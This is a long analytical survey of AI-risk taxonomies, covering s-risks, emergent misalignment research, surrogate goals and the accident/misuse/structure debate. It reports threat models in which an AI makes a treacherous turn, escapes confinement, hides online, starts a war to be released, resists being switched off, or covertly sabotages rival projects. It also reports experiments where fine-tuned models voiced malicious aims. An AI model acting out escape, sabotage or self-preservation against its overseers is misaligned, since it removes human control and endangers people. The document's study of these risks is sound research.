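How likely s-risks are depends partly on the definition. Many people think they are too unlikely to deserve much attention. In its profile *‘S-risks’*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours accepts that the future could contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen, especially if the population becomes enormous. But it guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction. Someone could agree with that guess and still think an s-risk, as Sotala and Gloor define it, is fairly probable.

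There are good reasons for optimism. Many people want happiness, and hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. Shulman argued in 2012 that even a weak preference for happiness might be enough for pleasure to outweigh pain overall, if advanced civilisations devoted some of their resources to producing as much pleasure or pain as possible. If they devoted 1 percent to pleasure and 0.01 percent to pain, with equal efficiency, they would produce a hundred times as much pleasure as pain, though the amount of pain could still be astronomical.

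Another argument, which Sotala and Gloor take from Ben West, is that people are mostly lazy rather than evil. They keep animals in factory farms because it is efficient, and would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. The same desire for efficiency could lead people to use programs that suffer, so the argument depends on which technology turns out to be most efficient.

The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group that publishes Baumann's work, replies that the chance of at least one s-risk occurring may be non-negligible even if each scenario is very unlikely. Like other disjunctive arguments, this one depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well. The group also cites factory farming as a precedent. In 2012 people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food. This is good evidence that a rich society can tolerate suffering on a large scale, but not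 that the scale will become astronomical.

In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) compares futures with no severe suffering, with about as much as today, and with an astronomical amount. If these contain 0, 1 and 10,000 units of suffering, lowering the chance of the worst future by 0.1 percentage points, in favour of one like today's, prevents about 10 units on average, while turning a future like today's into a perfect one prevents only 1. But if our best efforts would lower the chance of the worst future by only one in a million, they would prevent about 0.01 units, and we should work on ordinary suffering instead.

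Baumann acknowledges that taking such averages seriously can easily turn into basing our choices on any sufficiently terrible possibility, however improbable. He concludes that s-risks deserve a moderate share of attention.

### Digital minds and the weight of suffering

Most of the AI scenarios require software that can suffer, and nobody knows whether that is possible. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI might create huge numbers of them by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, it would be rarer. If computers cannot suffer at all, suffering subroutines and mind crime would be impossible, leaving mainly harm to people and animals. Sotala and Gloor wanted more research on what produces suffering, which would help whichever answer is right.

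Ethical theories also disagree about how much priority suffering should have. Sotala and Gloor answered that nearly every plausible theory gives us some reason to prevent it, so people with different values should look for measures that lower the risk of either suffering or extinction without raising the other. This depends on such measures existing, and Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, points out that reducing one of these risks may increase the other. For instance, protecting against extinction also preserves the futures in which things go badly. Even when the measures do not conflict, money spent on one is not available for the other.

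### Publicity

Writing about s-risks could itself be dangerous. An extortionist or an AI could learn from a detailed account of how to use suffering as a threat, and an organisation that announces how much it cares about suffering tells others what to threaten. But engineers cannot protect a system against threats they have never heard of, and general descriptions of sadism or blackmail reveal little that isn't already in history books.

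The groups in the field balance these concerns differently. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes plans for more outreach, including an introductory fellowship, videos and regular meetings. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that much of its research on when and how to intervene remains private, but does not give publicity as the reason. The Center on Long-Term Risk also studies whether its own projects could make s-risks worse.

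### Malicious personas and safer bargaining

80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than fifty people work explicitly on reducing s-risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering has a fundraising target of $200,000, which would pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff.

The Center on Long-Term Risk now does experiments, mainly on agential s-risks. It used to concentrate on suffering that results from conflict between AIs. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* also covers AIs that want to cause suffering for other reasons, such as spite, sadism or a desire to punish. A persona here is a group of character traits that tend to occur together in a language model.

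The main evidence that such characters can appear unexpectedly is a result called emergent misalignment. Researchers gave language models extra training on one narrow task, writing insecure computer code. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, the models then produced malicious advice and statements that AI should enslave people, and in some cases half their answers were misaligned. In another experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9 percent of the time after training on data that contained only unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture.

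These experiments are weak evidence about sadism, because saying that AI should enslave people differs from wanting them to suffer. But they do show that a model can come to behave maliciously without anyone intending it. A powerful AI that became cruel in this way would be an agential s-risk with an accidental origin.

Inoculation prompting is a countermeasure in which the training examples include an instruction to show the unwanted trait. The model can then produce the trait by following the instruction, so its general character has less need to change. In a simple test, researchers trained a model on answers in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. When the instruction was removed after training, the model answered in English but used capitals. Later work by the Center found that prompts similar to the instruction could bring the unwanted trait back. In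 its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center reported that it had decided to narrow this research to malevolent personas.

Its other project concerns threats and failed negotiations. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) describes ways for AIs to change how they bargain that leave every side better off, whatever their original strategies. One way is to adopt a surrogate goal. Suppose an AI cares about preventing torture, and a rival could exploit this. The AI builds a successor that cares slightly more about preventing something harmless, such as the making of a certain kind of useless metal ball. The rival now does best by threatening to make the balls. The successor concedes as much as the original AI would have, but if negotiations fail, the rival makes metal balls instead of carrying out torture.

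Another method is to simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting a real one. This would reduce suffering only if the simulated soldiers could not suffer; otherwise, the simulation would itself be a case of mind crime.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default, but worries that people or earlier AIs could rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might sensibly guard against misalignment by forbidding an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

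## 2018: sorting catastrophes by the AI's stage of development

In May 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger published a classification in the journal *AI & Society* that covered only extinction and the end of civilisation. They left out s-risks (risks of outcomes worse than extinction), mind crime, accidents with self-driving cars and unemployment as such, although their article discusses unemployment as a possible step towards extinction.

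Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger thought public debate had settled on two cases: AI that takes people's jobs, and a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips. They expected many other dangers in between, with different ones at each level of AI ability. Some of these were "orphaned", meaning that somebody had once described them but current researchers ignored them, perhaps because other risks were more fashionable.

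The article grew out of Turchin's 2015 map of AI failures. In *A Map*, he wrote that most of its ideas came from Yudkowsky, Bostrom and two blogs. At the time, he thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction before it began to improve itself. In 2018, he and Denkenberger were especially worried that researchers neglected the risks of narrow AI.

### Eight stages and ten kinds of agency

Turchin and Denkenberger arranged their examples in a table with eight rows and ten columns. The rows are ordered by the AI's increasing power, which also roughly indicates how long people have to prepare. The columns show who or what acts, and therefore who would need to be restrained.

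Narrow AI takes up two rows, one for the systems of 2018 and one for "robotic brains", slightly later systems that might control cars, drones or home robots and understand some language. The next level, "young AI", is slightly more capable than people and has begun to improve itself. It passes through four stages: it reaches human level, makes a treacherous turn, remains "jailed" by its makers, and then hides on the internet until it is strong enough to take over. Mature AI is either a singleton that rules the Earth or a "galactic AI" that has spread into space.

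Three columns cover people acting without much help from an AI's own decisions. These people make a mistake, want to kill everyone (Torres's error and terror), or "rationally" accept a small chance of disaster for personal gain. Another column covers an AI's errors and bugs. Three more cover AI that ignores human values, AI that misinterprets them, and AI that faithfully serves malevolent people. The rest cover several agents interacting, AI that is only a tool or answers questions, and the absence of an AI that could have prevented some other disaster.

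Half of the columns appear below, with dashes for empty cells.

| Stage | Human error | Human terror | "Rational" risk-taking | Non-aligned AI | Interacting agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI of 2018 | Accident in critical infrastructure | AI in dangerous biotechnology | Decisive advantage through narrow AI | – | Unemployment |
| Robotic brains | Wrong command to a robot army | Swarms of killer drones | Early use of untested AI | – | An economy that does not need people |
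| Human-level AI | – | – | – | – | Robots replace people |
| Treacherous turn | – | – | – | AI kills people to dominate the world | – |
| Jailed AI | – | – | – | AI causes a catastrophe in order to escape | – |
| Hidden AI | – | – | – | AI uses people's atoms as material | – |
| Singleton | – | – | – | Paperclip maker | Cold war between two AIs |
| Galactic AI | – | – | – | – | Attack by an alien AI |

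The row for robotic brains shows that similar machines can need different safeguards. An army could require a second officer to confirm an order, the police could watch for people buying drones in bulk, and a regulator could insist on tests before release. The omitted columns include a virus that pays people to improve it, a super-addictive drug designed with AI, and other catastrophes that nobody has the means to control.

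In the column for interacting agents, companies and workers cause the unemployment, while the cold war further down is between two AIs. A government could tax or regulate the companies, but it would probably have no influence over two AIs that had divided the Earth between them.

### Viruses and a slow decline

The narrow-AI danger that Turchin and Denkenberger describe in most detail is a computer virus with some intelligence. It might find weaknesses in software, adapt to many kinds of machine and write emails that resemble the victim's own correspondence. The damage would depend on what computers control. In 2018 few computers could hurt anyone directly, but the spread of robots and connected devices would change that. Delaying superintelligence could make these viruses more dangerous, because they would have more of this hardware to attack.

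A virus that attacked only one kind of system would probably not cause extinction. Extinction would take many viruses at once, or one that could infect almost every computer, and somebody would probably have to design it for maximum damage. If such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies could adapt and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems.

One variant, a future form of ransomware, could improve itself without being able to program. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The future version might keep the money in cryptocurrency and use it to hire some people to spread the virus and others to give it new abilities.

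Narrow AI might also cause humanity to die out slowly. Turchin and Denkenberger compare workers whose labor has lost its value with a species losing its habitat. Unemployed people with a basic income might turn to extremely addictive entertainment and stop having children, and within about a century humanity could be an endangered species. This would require almost everyone to stop having children. If 1 percent of eight billion people refused, and their numbers grew by 2 percent a year, they would number about 580 million after a century.

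The step from serious harm to extinction is weak in several of the narrow-AI scenarios. For example, the article suggests that election interference could lead to civil wars, with a small chance that civilisation collapses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that it is much easier to show that AI could cause severe disruption than to show that it could cause extinction.

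### Young AI in a hurry

Turchin and Denkenberger considered young AI the new element in their scheme. A young AI has little time, because its owners may switch it off or a rival may overtake it. Almost any final goal would require the same things first, mainly survival and power. At this stage, a paperclip maker, an AI that wants to maximise smiles and a truly benevolent AI would therefore behave in nearly the same way.

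A superintelligence might take over without hurting anyone, but a young AI would have to use cruder methods. It might start a nuclear war so that its operators would release it to help them win. After it escaped, its owners would probably still have its code and could launch a copy to hunt it down. Killing everyone would prevent this, stop other teams from building rivals, and make the world easier for the AI to predict.

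But a young AI would run on computers that people power and repair, and a nuclear war would destroy many of those computers. Turchin and Denkenberger recognise that the AI may need people for a while, and suggest that it might enslave some. An AI that depends on people has a strong reason not to kill everyone. The extinction scenarios are more plausible for an AI that already has its own robots but is not yet clever enough to take over peacefully.

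Even a benevolent AI might threaten to destroy humanity to get its way. Suppose it expects victory to produce a trillion happy lives, while doing nothing would preserve the eight billion people alive now. If it multiplies lives by probabilities, a threat with a 1 percent chance of success is worth ten billion lives, so it would make the threat even if it expected to kill everybody in the other 99 percent of cases.

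### Wars between AIs

If several AIs took off at the same time, they might share the world or fight over it. Turchin and Denkenberger thought researchers had neglected wars between AIs because most expected a single winner. A war with physical weapons would be the most dangerous kind for people, who could die from its side effects, just as a nuclear war between two states could harm everyone else.

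As with threats of suffering, enemies of an AI that cares about people can threaten it by threatening them. Two benevolent AIs might also fight each other, for example if one cared only about people and the other about all living things. People would probably be fine under either. In theory, AIs could avoid war by showing each other their source code and agreeing on a combined goal, but the code they show might be fake.

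*Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, a related book chapter by Turchin and Denkenberger, argues that any AI with goals covering the whole Earth will arm itself. Its possible enemies include its owners, states, other teams and other AIs. The chapter compares such an AI to communism, which promised workers a better life. Communism came to seem achievable only if the whole world adopted it, and this contributed to the Cold War.

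The chapter counts as military any means of killing an opponent or changing the opponent's will without negotiation. One of its examples is an AI frightening researchers on rival teams with late-night phone calls. The term is so broad that an ambitious AI will become military almost by definition. Whether it would need weapons that threaten humanity depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is.

### Benevolent AIs and AIs that stop

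Some of the failures in the article come from AIs that are trying to help. An AI that came to believe in an afterlife might kill people to send them to paradise. An AI that gave great weight to tiny probabilities might kill everyone now to rule out a very small chance of endless suffering. Turchin and Denkenberger also imagine an AI that learns human values from the most popular television series, then *Game of Thrones*, when trying to work out what people would want if they were wiser.

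Several of these AIs would not cause extinction. They might keep people safe in something like a prison, or make everyone happy and alike. Such outcomes could be terrible, but they fall outside the scope the article sets at the start.

A mature AI could also cause a catastrophe by stopping, a failure already on Turchin's map. The power supply, medical implants and defences against other AIs might fail with it, and military drones might carry on without supervision. The AI could stop because of a bug, because its parts were in conflict, or because it had completed its task.

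The article supports this with Alan Turing's halting problem, which it describes as the impossibility of predicting when a program will stop before running it. Turing proved something narrower, that no single method can tell for every possible program whether it will stop. The answer is still obvious for many programs, such as one that counts to ten and ends. An AI's designers could try to use parts whose behavior they can prove.

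An AI might also halt for philosophical reasons. It could decide that its goals are arbitrary, or notice that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips. In *A Map*, Turchin explains that people get past such thoughts because they have pain, instincts and emotions, which an AI able to rewrite its own code might lack. But an AI built to make paperclips does not need proof that paperclips are worth making. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI is unlikely to halt at a late stage.

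### Whether one remedy could cover every stage

Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that no single solution can cover all the risks of AI. Giving an AI human values would help with the paperclip maker, but not with a virus that does what a hostile army wants or a war between two benevolent AIs. Antivirus software might stop the virus but not a superintelligence. Even a successful ban on AI would leave people without AI's help against engineered diseases.

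The conclusion is right, but partly because of how they drew the table. It has a column for disasters that AI fails to prevent, so no restriction on AI could cover every case. The stages also follow one another, so an early remedy can prevent later dangers. By my reading, an effective ban on self-improving AI would remove the table's last five rows and 12 of its 26 examples, which is a lot for one measure, although the viruses would remain.

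### The seven-day gap

The wars between AIs depend on several takeoffs happening at once. To show that this was likely, Turchin and Denkenberger assumed that about 100 teams were working on AGI and would succeed at evenly spaced times over two years, or about one every seven days. They doubted that an AI could gain a decisive advantage in a week, since it must test each new version of itself.

The result changes greatly with the assumptions:

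| Teams | How their successes are spread | Gap between the first two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Evenly over one year | About 9 hours |
| 100 | Evenly over two years | About 7 days |
| 10 | Evenly over two years | About 73 days |
| 5 | Evenly over two years | About 146 days |
| 100 | In a bell curve, with about 95 percent inside two years | About 66 days on average |

The case with 1,000 teams comes from the chapter on military AI, which adds that most such teams are not working on AGI. The article itself counts only about ten main players, such as Google. By 2026 even ten looks high for the most advanced systems, and Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes AGI as the project of a handful of very large companies. The bell curve matters because it makes the earliest team an outlier, well ahead of most of the others.

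If a takeoff lasts 30 days and projects start seven days apart, four rivals will start before the leader finishes, but none will if projects start 73 days apart. The leader's advantage also depends on how fast the AIs improve. An AI that doubles its ability every week is twice as capable as a rival one week behind it, while one that doubles every day is 128 times as capable.

Turchin and Denkenberger have a better argument that does not depend on the number of teams. When one team starts, a rival that finds out may launch its own system before it is ready. They cite the rival telephone patents, filed within hours of each other. But close races are easy to remember, and the race to build the first atomic bombs was not close. A hurried launch also requires a rival with a nearly finished system. The gap of a few months that Amodei described between American AI companies is short enough for a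 race, but may be too long for takeoffs that last only weeks to overlap.

### Dates and a fast takeoff

The dates in the article come mainly from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers. On average, the researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, or by 2061.

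Turchin and Denkenberger also write that around 10 percent of researchers expected human-level AI as early as 2023. But the survey found that researchers gave it an average probability of 10 percent within nine years, or by 2025. That doesn't mean 10 percent of them expected it, because the average would be the same if every researcher gave it a 10 percent chance and none expected it to happen.

The article's dates are hard to reconcile. It puts human-level AI at about 2061 and the singleton at 2100, but estimates that the stages between them will take weeks to years. It concludes that most of the risks could occur within less than a decade.

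Forecasts have since moved much closer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey that put a 50 percent chance of automating all tasks at 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. When the survey asked about all occupations instead, the date was 2116, so the wording alone may have shifted it by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. The order of the stages could still be right, but the table is a poor guide to how much time people have to prepare.

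The order depends on recursive self-improvement. In the article's baseline, AI advances steadily until one system can improve itself and then far surpasses the others. The researchers whose dates the article borrows doubted this. Their median estimate was a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching human level.

Halfway down the table, the rows also stop sorting AIs by ability. "Jailed" and "hidden" describe how far an AI has got in betraying its owners and escaping. An AI that stayed loyal to a government while helping it conquer the world would skip both stages. Turchin and Denkenberger consider a fast takeoff more likely for an AI that cooperates with its owners, because it doesn't have to hide from them or fight them.

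### Empty cells and missing probabilities

Only 26 of the table's 80 cells contain an example. Some gaps make sense, since the narrow AI of 2018 could not have ruled the galaxy. It is harder to explain why the columns for human error, terror and risk-taking are all empty from human-level AI onwards, because someone still has to decide when to start a self-improving AI, and could do so too early or with the wrong settings.

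The table does not show whether an empty cell means that a disaster is impossible, that it is unlikely, or that nobody has thought about it. This is a missed opportunity, because examining the gaps is one of the best ways to use a table to find overlooked risks.

Some filled cells are doubtful too. The example of blackmail with a doomsday weapon is in the column for AI that serves malevolent people, but in the text the AI makes the threat for its own purposes.

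Turchin and Denkenberger left the relative probability of each risk to later work, but they did make some comparisons. They expected the danger to peak after the first self-improving AI appears and before one or more AIs gain global power. They also thought an AI was less likely to kill people for their atoms than earlier writers had supposed. Without numbers, readers cannot tell how much more attention drone swarms deserve than philosophical paralysis.

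Numbers would not necessarily have solved this. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who cite the article in their review of 81 papers on existential risk from AI, argue that calculated dates and probabilities can make speculation look objective. They also found that such papers rarely discuss the chips, money and politics AI depends on. The seven-day gap is open to both criticisms because it is a precise figure based on a guess, and the guess leaves out the cost of the computers a serious project needs.

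### Close to structural risk

Two of the columns are close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structure nine months later. Turchin and Denkenberger put "rational" in quotation marks because people who take a risk for profit or fame do not consider how many others are taking the same risk. A 1 percent chance of disaster may seem acceptable to one company, but if 100 companies each take it independently, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent.

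The column for interacting agents is even closer to the 2019 scheme. It covers situations such as arms races, in which sensible individual choices harm everyone. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that regulating any one participant will not prevent this, and that measures have to affect the whole of society. Structural risk in the 2019 scheme has much the same cause and the same kind of remedy.

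But they did not follow this idea through. The column has no example of a race between AI developers, and it includes an attack by an alien AI, which need not involve any failure of cooperation. The risk-taking column ends before human-level AI, where the 2013 race model begins. Because each example appears in only one place, the table also cannot show competition causing an accident listed in another column. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) later made the AI race one of its four categories and separately discussed how the categories are connected.

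The article recognises that accidents usually have causes at several levels, from missing regulation and short-sighted managers to programmers and operators. But it recommends focusing on the main contributor, whose failure or malice directly causes the harm. In a race, that would mean correcting the company whose AI failed, while its competitors would still be under the same pressure to skip tests.

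## 2016 to 2019: accidents and misuse become the usual pair, and structure is added

By May 2018, when Turchin and Denkenberger published their ten columns, many people who worked on AI were using only two categories, accidents and misuse. The main source for each category was a report that covered it and deliberately left out the other. Neither report was meant to classify AI risk as a whole.

### Accidents

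Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote for people who build machine learning systems. They thought that talk of superintelligence could lead to needless speculation, so they illustrated most of their points with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design, and sorted them by where the design process goes wrong:

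- **The goal is wrong.** A robot rewarded for cleaning quickly knocks over a vase. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own vision.
- **The goal is right, but checking it often costs too much.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask people about every object.
- **The goal is right, but the robot learns badly.** It experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or it takes habits from the office to a factory, where they are dangerous.

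Engineers can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but they cannot list everything else the robot should leave alone. If they instead penalise every change in the room, the robot has an incentive to stop people from changing anything.

All of these problems would fit in the "by mistake" column of Yampolskiy's matrix. Near the end of the paper, Amodei and colleagues list six related topics that they leave to others, including "abuse" and "policy". They distinguish abuse, such as training a program to break into websites, from security problems, such as attacks that fool somebody else's face recognition system.

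### Malicious use

In February 2017, a workshop in Oxford discussed "bad actor risks" in AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), the report that followed a year later, had 26 authors, including Amodei, Yampolskiy and Dafoe. It considers only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and only cases in which someone uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine another party's security. It therefore covers both kinds of criminal that Amodei and colleagues had distinguished.

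The report divides threats into digital, physical and political ones. A typical digital threat is a personalised email that tricks its reader into giving away a password. Criminals used to choose between sending a crude message to millions of people and writing a convincing one to a few. If AI can write a convincing message for each recipient, criminals can send those to millions, and so can people who lacked the skill or time to write them. The physical threats include swarms of small drones, and the political ones include mass surveillance and fake videos.

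Brundage and colleagues contrasted their subject with AI safety, which they described as concerned with unintended harm. Their report also excluded mass unemployment and threats from interactions between people who mean no harm, such as a "race to the bottom" on safety, for which they cited the 2013 race model. They nevertheless called these threats real, important and urgent. Dafoe was a co-author of the report, and a year later he and Zwetsloot proposed structure as a category to cover such threats.

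The boundary between accidents and misuse was not yet settled. Brundage and colleagues called algorithmic bias an unintentional form of misuse, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe later called it accidental. Yampolskiy's scheme was also getting simpler. In October 2016, he and Spellchecker summarised it as three likely reasons for a dangerous AI: deliberate actions, engineering mistakes and the environment. The environment matters least, and the other two nearly match the later pair of misuse and accidents.

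### Structure in two directions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their essay on 11 February 2019 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. They called the division into misuse and accidents "a prevailing approach in the field" and objected that both perspectives tend to cover only the last step before the harm, when a person misuses a system or the system misbehaves.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared AI with the railways of 1914. According to one prominent account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced European states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a large war. Historians still debate how much this mattered. But if the account is right, the railways made the war more likely even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

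The objection about focusing on the last step before a harm is a little unfair to the two earlier reports. Amodei and colleagues looked for faults in a system's design, long before any harm, and Brundage and colleagues discussed how researchers publish and how universities teach engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's stronger version of the objection is that people who think in terms of accidents or misuse look for a single person or group whose different behavior would have prevented the harm. In many situations, changing one participant's behavior leaves the risk almost as high as before.

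If ten competing companies each have an independent 50 percent chance of skipping a safety test, the chance that at least one skips it is 99.9 percent. Making one company perfectly careful would lower that only to 99.8 percent, while a law that reduced every company's chance to 5 percent would lower it to 40 percent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made the same point with the example of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

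Their structural perspective works in two directions, one of which is the effect of AI on incentives. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack, for instance with missiles on hidden submarines. If AI helps a rival find those submarines by analysing more data, a state may fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to use them early in a crisis. AI would then have made war more likely, even if the war itself might involve no AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were not sure how plausible this scenario was. They gave monopolies, job losses and the erosion of privacy as other possible effects.

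The other direction is the effect of incentives on AI, which they illustrated with the Uber crash of 2018. Engineers had switched off the car's emergency braking to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects. More skilled engineers might have helped, but they would have been under the same pressure.

Governments can reduce such pressure at home through regulation and legal liability, which apply to every company at once, but no authority can do this between states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the US would build fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed.

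Few of these ideas were new. Earlier writers had described races in detail, and Sotala had warned in 2018 that a limited AI catastrophe could weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, so a later AI project might fail even worse. The 2019 essay presents the division into accidents and misuse as the existing approach and does not discuss any earlier taxonomies, though some had more categories.

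*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019), from the same month, still starts from the taxonomies of Yampolskiy, Turchin and Bostrom, along with the malicious use report. It proposes looking for methods to block each pathway in turn, so that as many pathways as possible are covered. Overlapping categories are useful for this purpose because a danger that one list misses may appear on another.

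### The older categories under the new labels

The table below applies the 2019 definitions to Yampolskiy's eight cells, Turchin and Denkenberger's ten columns, and the nine ways Sotala's summary lists for an AI to become free to act. A category goes under structure if incentives explain the danger better than anyone's mistake or malice does.

| 2019 label | Yampolskiy's cells | Turchin and Denkenberger's columns | Sotala's routes to autonomy |
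|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | By mistake, before release (c) and after (d); environment, before (e) and after (f); independently, before (g) and after (h) | Human error; AI's errors and bugs; AI that ignores human values; AI that misinterprets them; AI that is only a tool or answers questions | Escape by manipulating people; escape through a technical weakness; release on ethical grounds; release in desperation; release because the AI seems weak; release because its values seem good |
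| Misuse | On purpose, before release (a) and after (b) | Human terror; AI that serves malevolent people | Release for crime or terrorism |
| Structure | – | "Rational" risk-taking; interacting agents | Release for profit or because of competition; control from within confinement |
| None | – | No AI to prevent some other disaster | – |

Seventeen of the 27 categories in the older schemes are accidents, five are misuse, four are structural and one fits none of the three. Most of the distinctions in those schemes are therefore lost under the single label "accident".

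Some of these placements are debatable. Turchin and Denkenberger say the column for tools covers an AI whose advice looks good but is bad, which is an accident. However, one of their examples is an AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, which suggests misuse. A dying person who releases a dangerous AI for a small chance of survival does not want it to harm anyone, which suggests an accident. But the 2019 definition of misuse includes unethical use without malice, and many people would call it unethical to endanger everyone for that chance.

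The risk that an AI gains control while still confined is structural because people may have good reasons to give up control gradually. In a 2016 post, Sotala repeated an observation by Bostrom and Yudkowsky that officials often follow procedures to the letter so that nobody can blame them for mistakes. Obeying an AI with a good record would protect them even better. The operators of some missile defence systems were officially in charge, but already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

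One scenario can also need all three labels. In one of Sotala's examples, Google lets an AI adviser guide its strategy and becomes more powerful. On the AI's advice, the company takes increasingly questionable actions, and society is too weak to stop it. The AI also writes code that secretly sabotages other companies' AI projects. The sabotage is an accident if Google's managers did not intend it, their questionable actions are misuse, and the rewards for following the AI's advice are structural. Sotala classifies the scenario by different facts, including that there is one AI, that it has a decisive advantage and that nobody released it.

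### What the triad leaves out and what it offers

The 2019 triad does not separate risks by when they can be found. A misaligned goal that engineers could find before release gets the same label as a fault that appears only after years of use, though pre-release testing can catch only the misaligned goal. The triad also does not separate risks by how capable the AI is. A fraudster with a fake video and a dictator with an obedient superintelligence are both misusing AI, but closing an account will stop only the fraudster.

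The label "accident" covers both a cosmic ray that changes one bit of memory and a treacherous turn, because the makers intended neither, even though only the second involves a system that can plan to pass a safety test. The scheme also doesn't separate risks by severity, so an insulting chatbot and the extinction of humanity can both count as accidents. This is a smaller fault, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe were writing for policymakers about AI risks in general, not only catastrophes.

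The accident, misuse and structure scheme is easy to remember and, unlike Yampolskiy's "environment" column, suggests who should act. Engineers can reduce accidents by making systems more reliable and easier to understand. Companies and governments can keep dangerous systems away from people who would misuse them. Structural problems need laws, institutions or agreements that change the behavior of many people together.

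The labels also suggest which experts to consult. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that people concerned with misuse looked to fields such as biotechnology, where the same research can help or harm, and that people concerned with accidents looked to machine learning. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add social scientists and historians, who study how wars and other disasters can happen without anyone wanting them.

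This advantage depends on choosing the right label. Slattery and colleagues give the example of a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, and place it in Yampolskiy's cell b. Under the triad it looks like misuse, which suggests finding the person responsible. But if researchers release such models because publication improves their reputations, stopping one propagandist will not prevent another from using the same model.

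### Whether negligence is an accident

The strongest objections to the pair came from people who thought the most likely disasters fit neither label. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that calling a catastrophe an "accident" makes it sound unpredictable and excuses the people who caused it, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. He expected something between the two, because almost nobody wants human extinction but many people are somewhat selfish and will accept a small risk of it for a large personal benefit. He therefore thought most existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change.

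Several readers replied that people often blame someone for an accident. Rohin Shah pointed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to suggest that nobody had done wrong. Krueger agreed this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful.

Steven Byrnes wanted to keep a word for cases where an AI kills everyone even though the people who turned it on did not want it to. In his experience, newcomers often assume that warnings about AI are about people deliberately using it to kill. Rob Bensinger added that if someone tries to become a dictator but cannot control the AI, that should count as an accident, because the AI would do the same damage whatever that person wanted.

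Part of this dispute goes back to the 2016 paper, in which Amodei and colleagues first call accidents "unintended and harmful behavior" and later describe a system that produces "harmful and unexpected results". If a company sells a product it knows may kill someone, a resulting death is unintended but hardly unexpected. Byrnes was defending the wider meaning, unintended harm, while Krueger was attacking the narrower one, unexpected harm.

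A reader of *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post by Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, suggested borrowing a finer scale from the law. The invented examples below concern a company whose driving program hits a cyclist.

| Legal category | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Somebody wants the harm | An engineer programs the car to hit cyclists |
| Oblique intent | The harm is a known side effect | Managers know that the car will hit some cyclists, but sell it |
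| Recklessness | The harm is a known possibility | The car fails a test with cyclists, and managers hope for the best |
| Negligence | They should have known of the possibility | Nobody tests the car with cyclists |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected them to know | The fault appears despite thorough tests |

On this scale the Uber engineers were probably reckless, since they switched off a brake and must have realised this could make the car less safe. The scale would also help classify the careless release that fits badly into Yampolskiy's matrix. But investigators can apply it only if they find out what people knew, and it does not record why a company took the risk. It may not make developers more careful either. Bensinger thought researchers who heard of "recklessness risk" would notice they did not feel reckless at work and conclude that the warning was about somebody else.

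### Whether structure is a category

Structural risk overlaps with accidents and misuse, which is a problem if it is a separate category but not if it is a perspective. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called it a perspective, but they also introduced it with "other kinds of risk" that accidents and misuse do not cover, which makes it sound like a third category. Clarke and Whittlestone tried to clear this up by arguing that people can examine any AI risk from a structural perspective, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the total is structural. People can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, or how much changing them would help.

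Krueger recommended their post as a good introduction, but his claim that most existential risk is structural is the kind of claim they warn against in it. The claim is easier to defend if it means that incentives are an important cause of most existential risks, which would be compatible with most AI disasters also being accidents.

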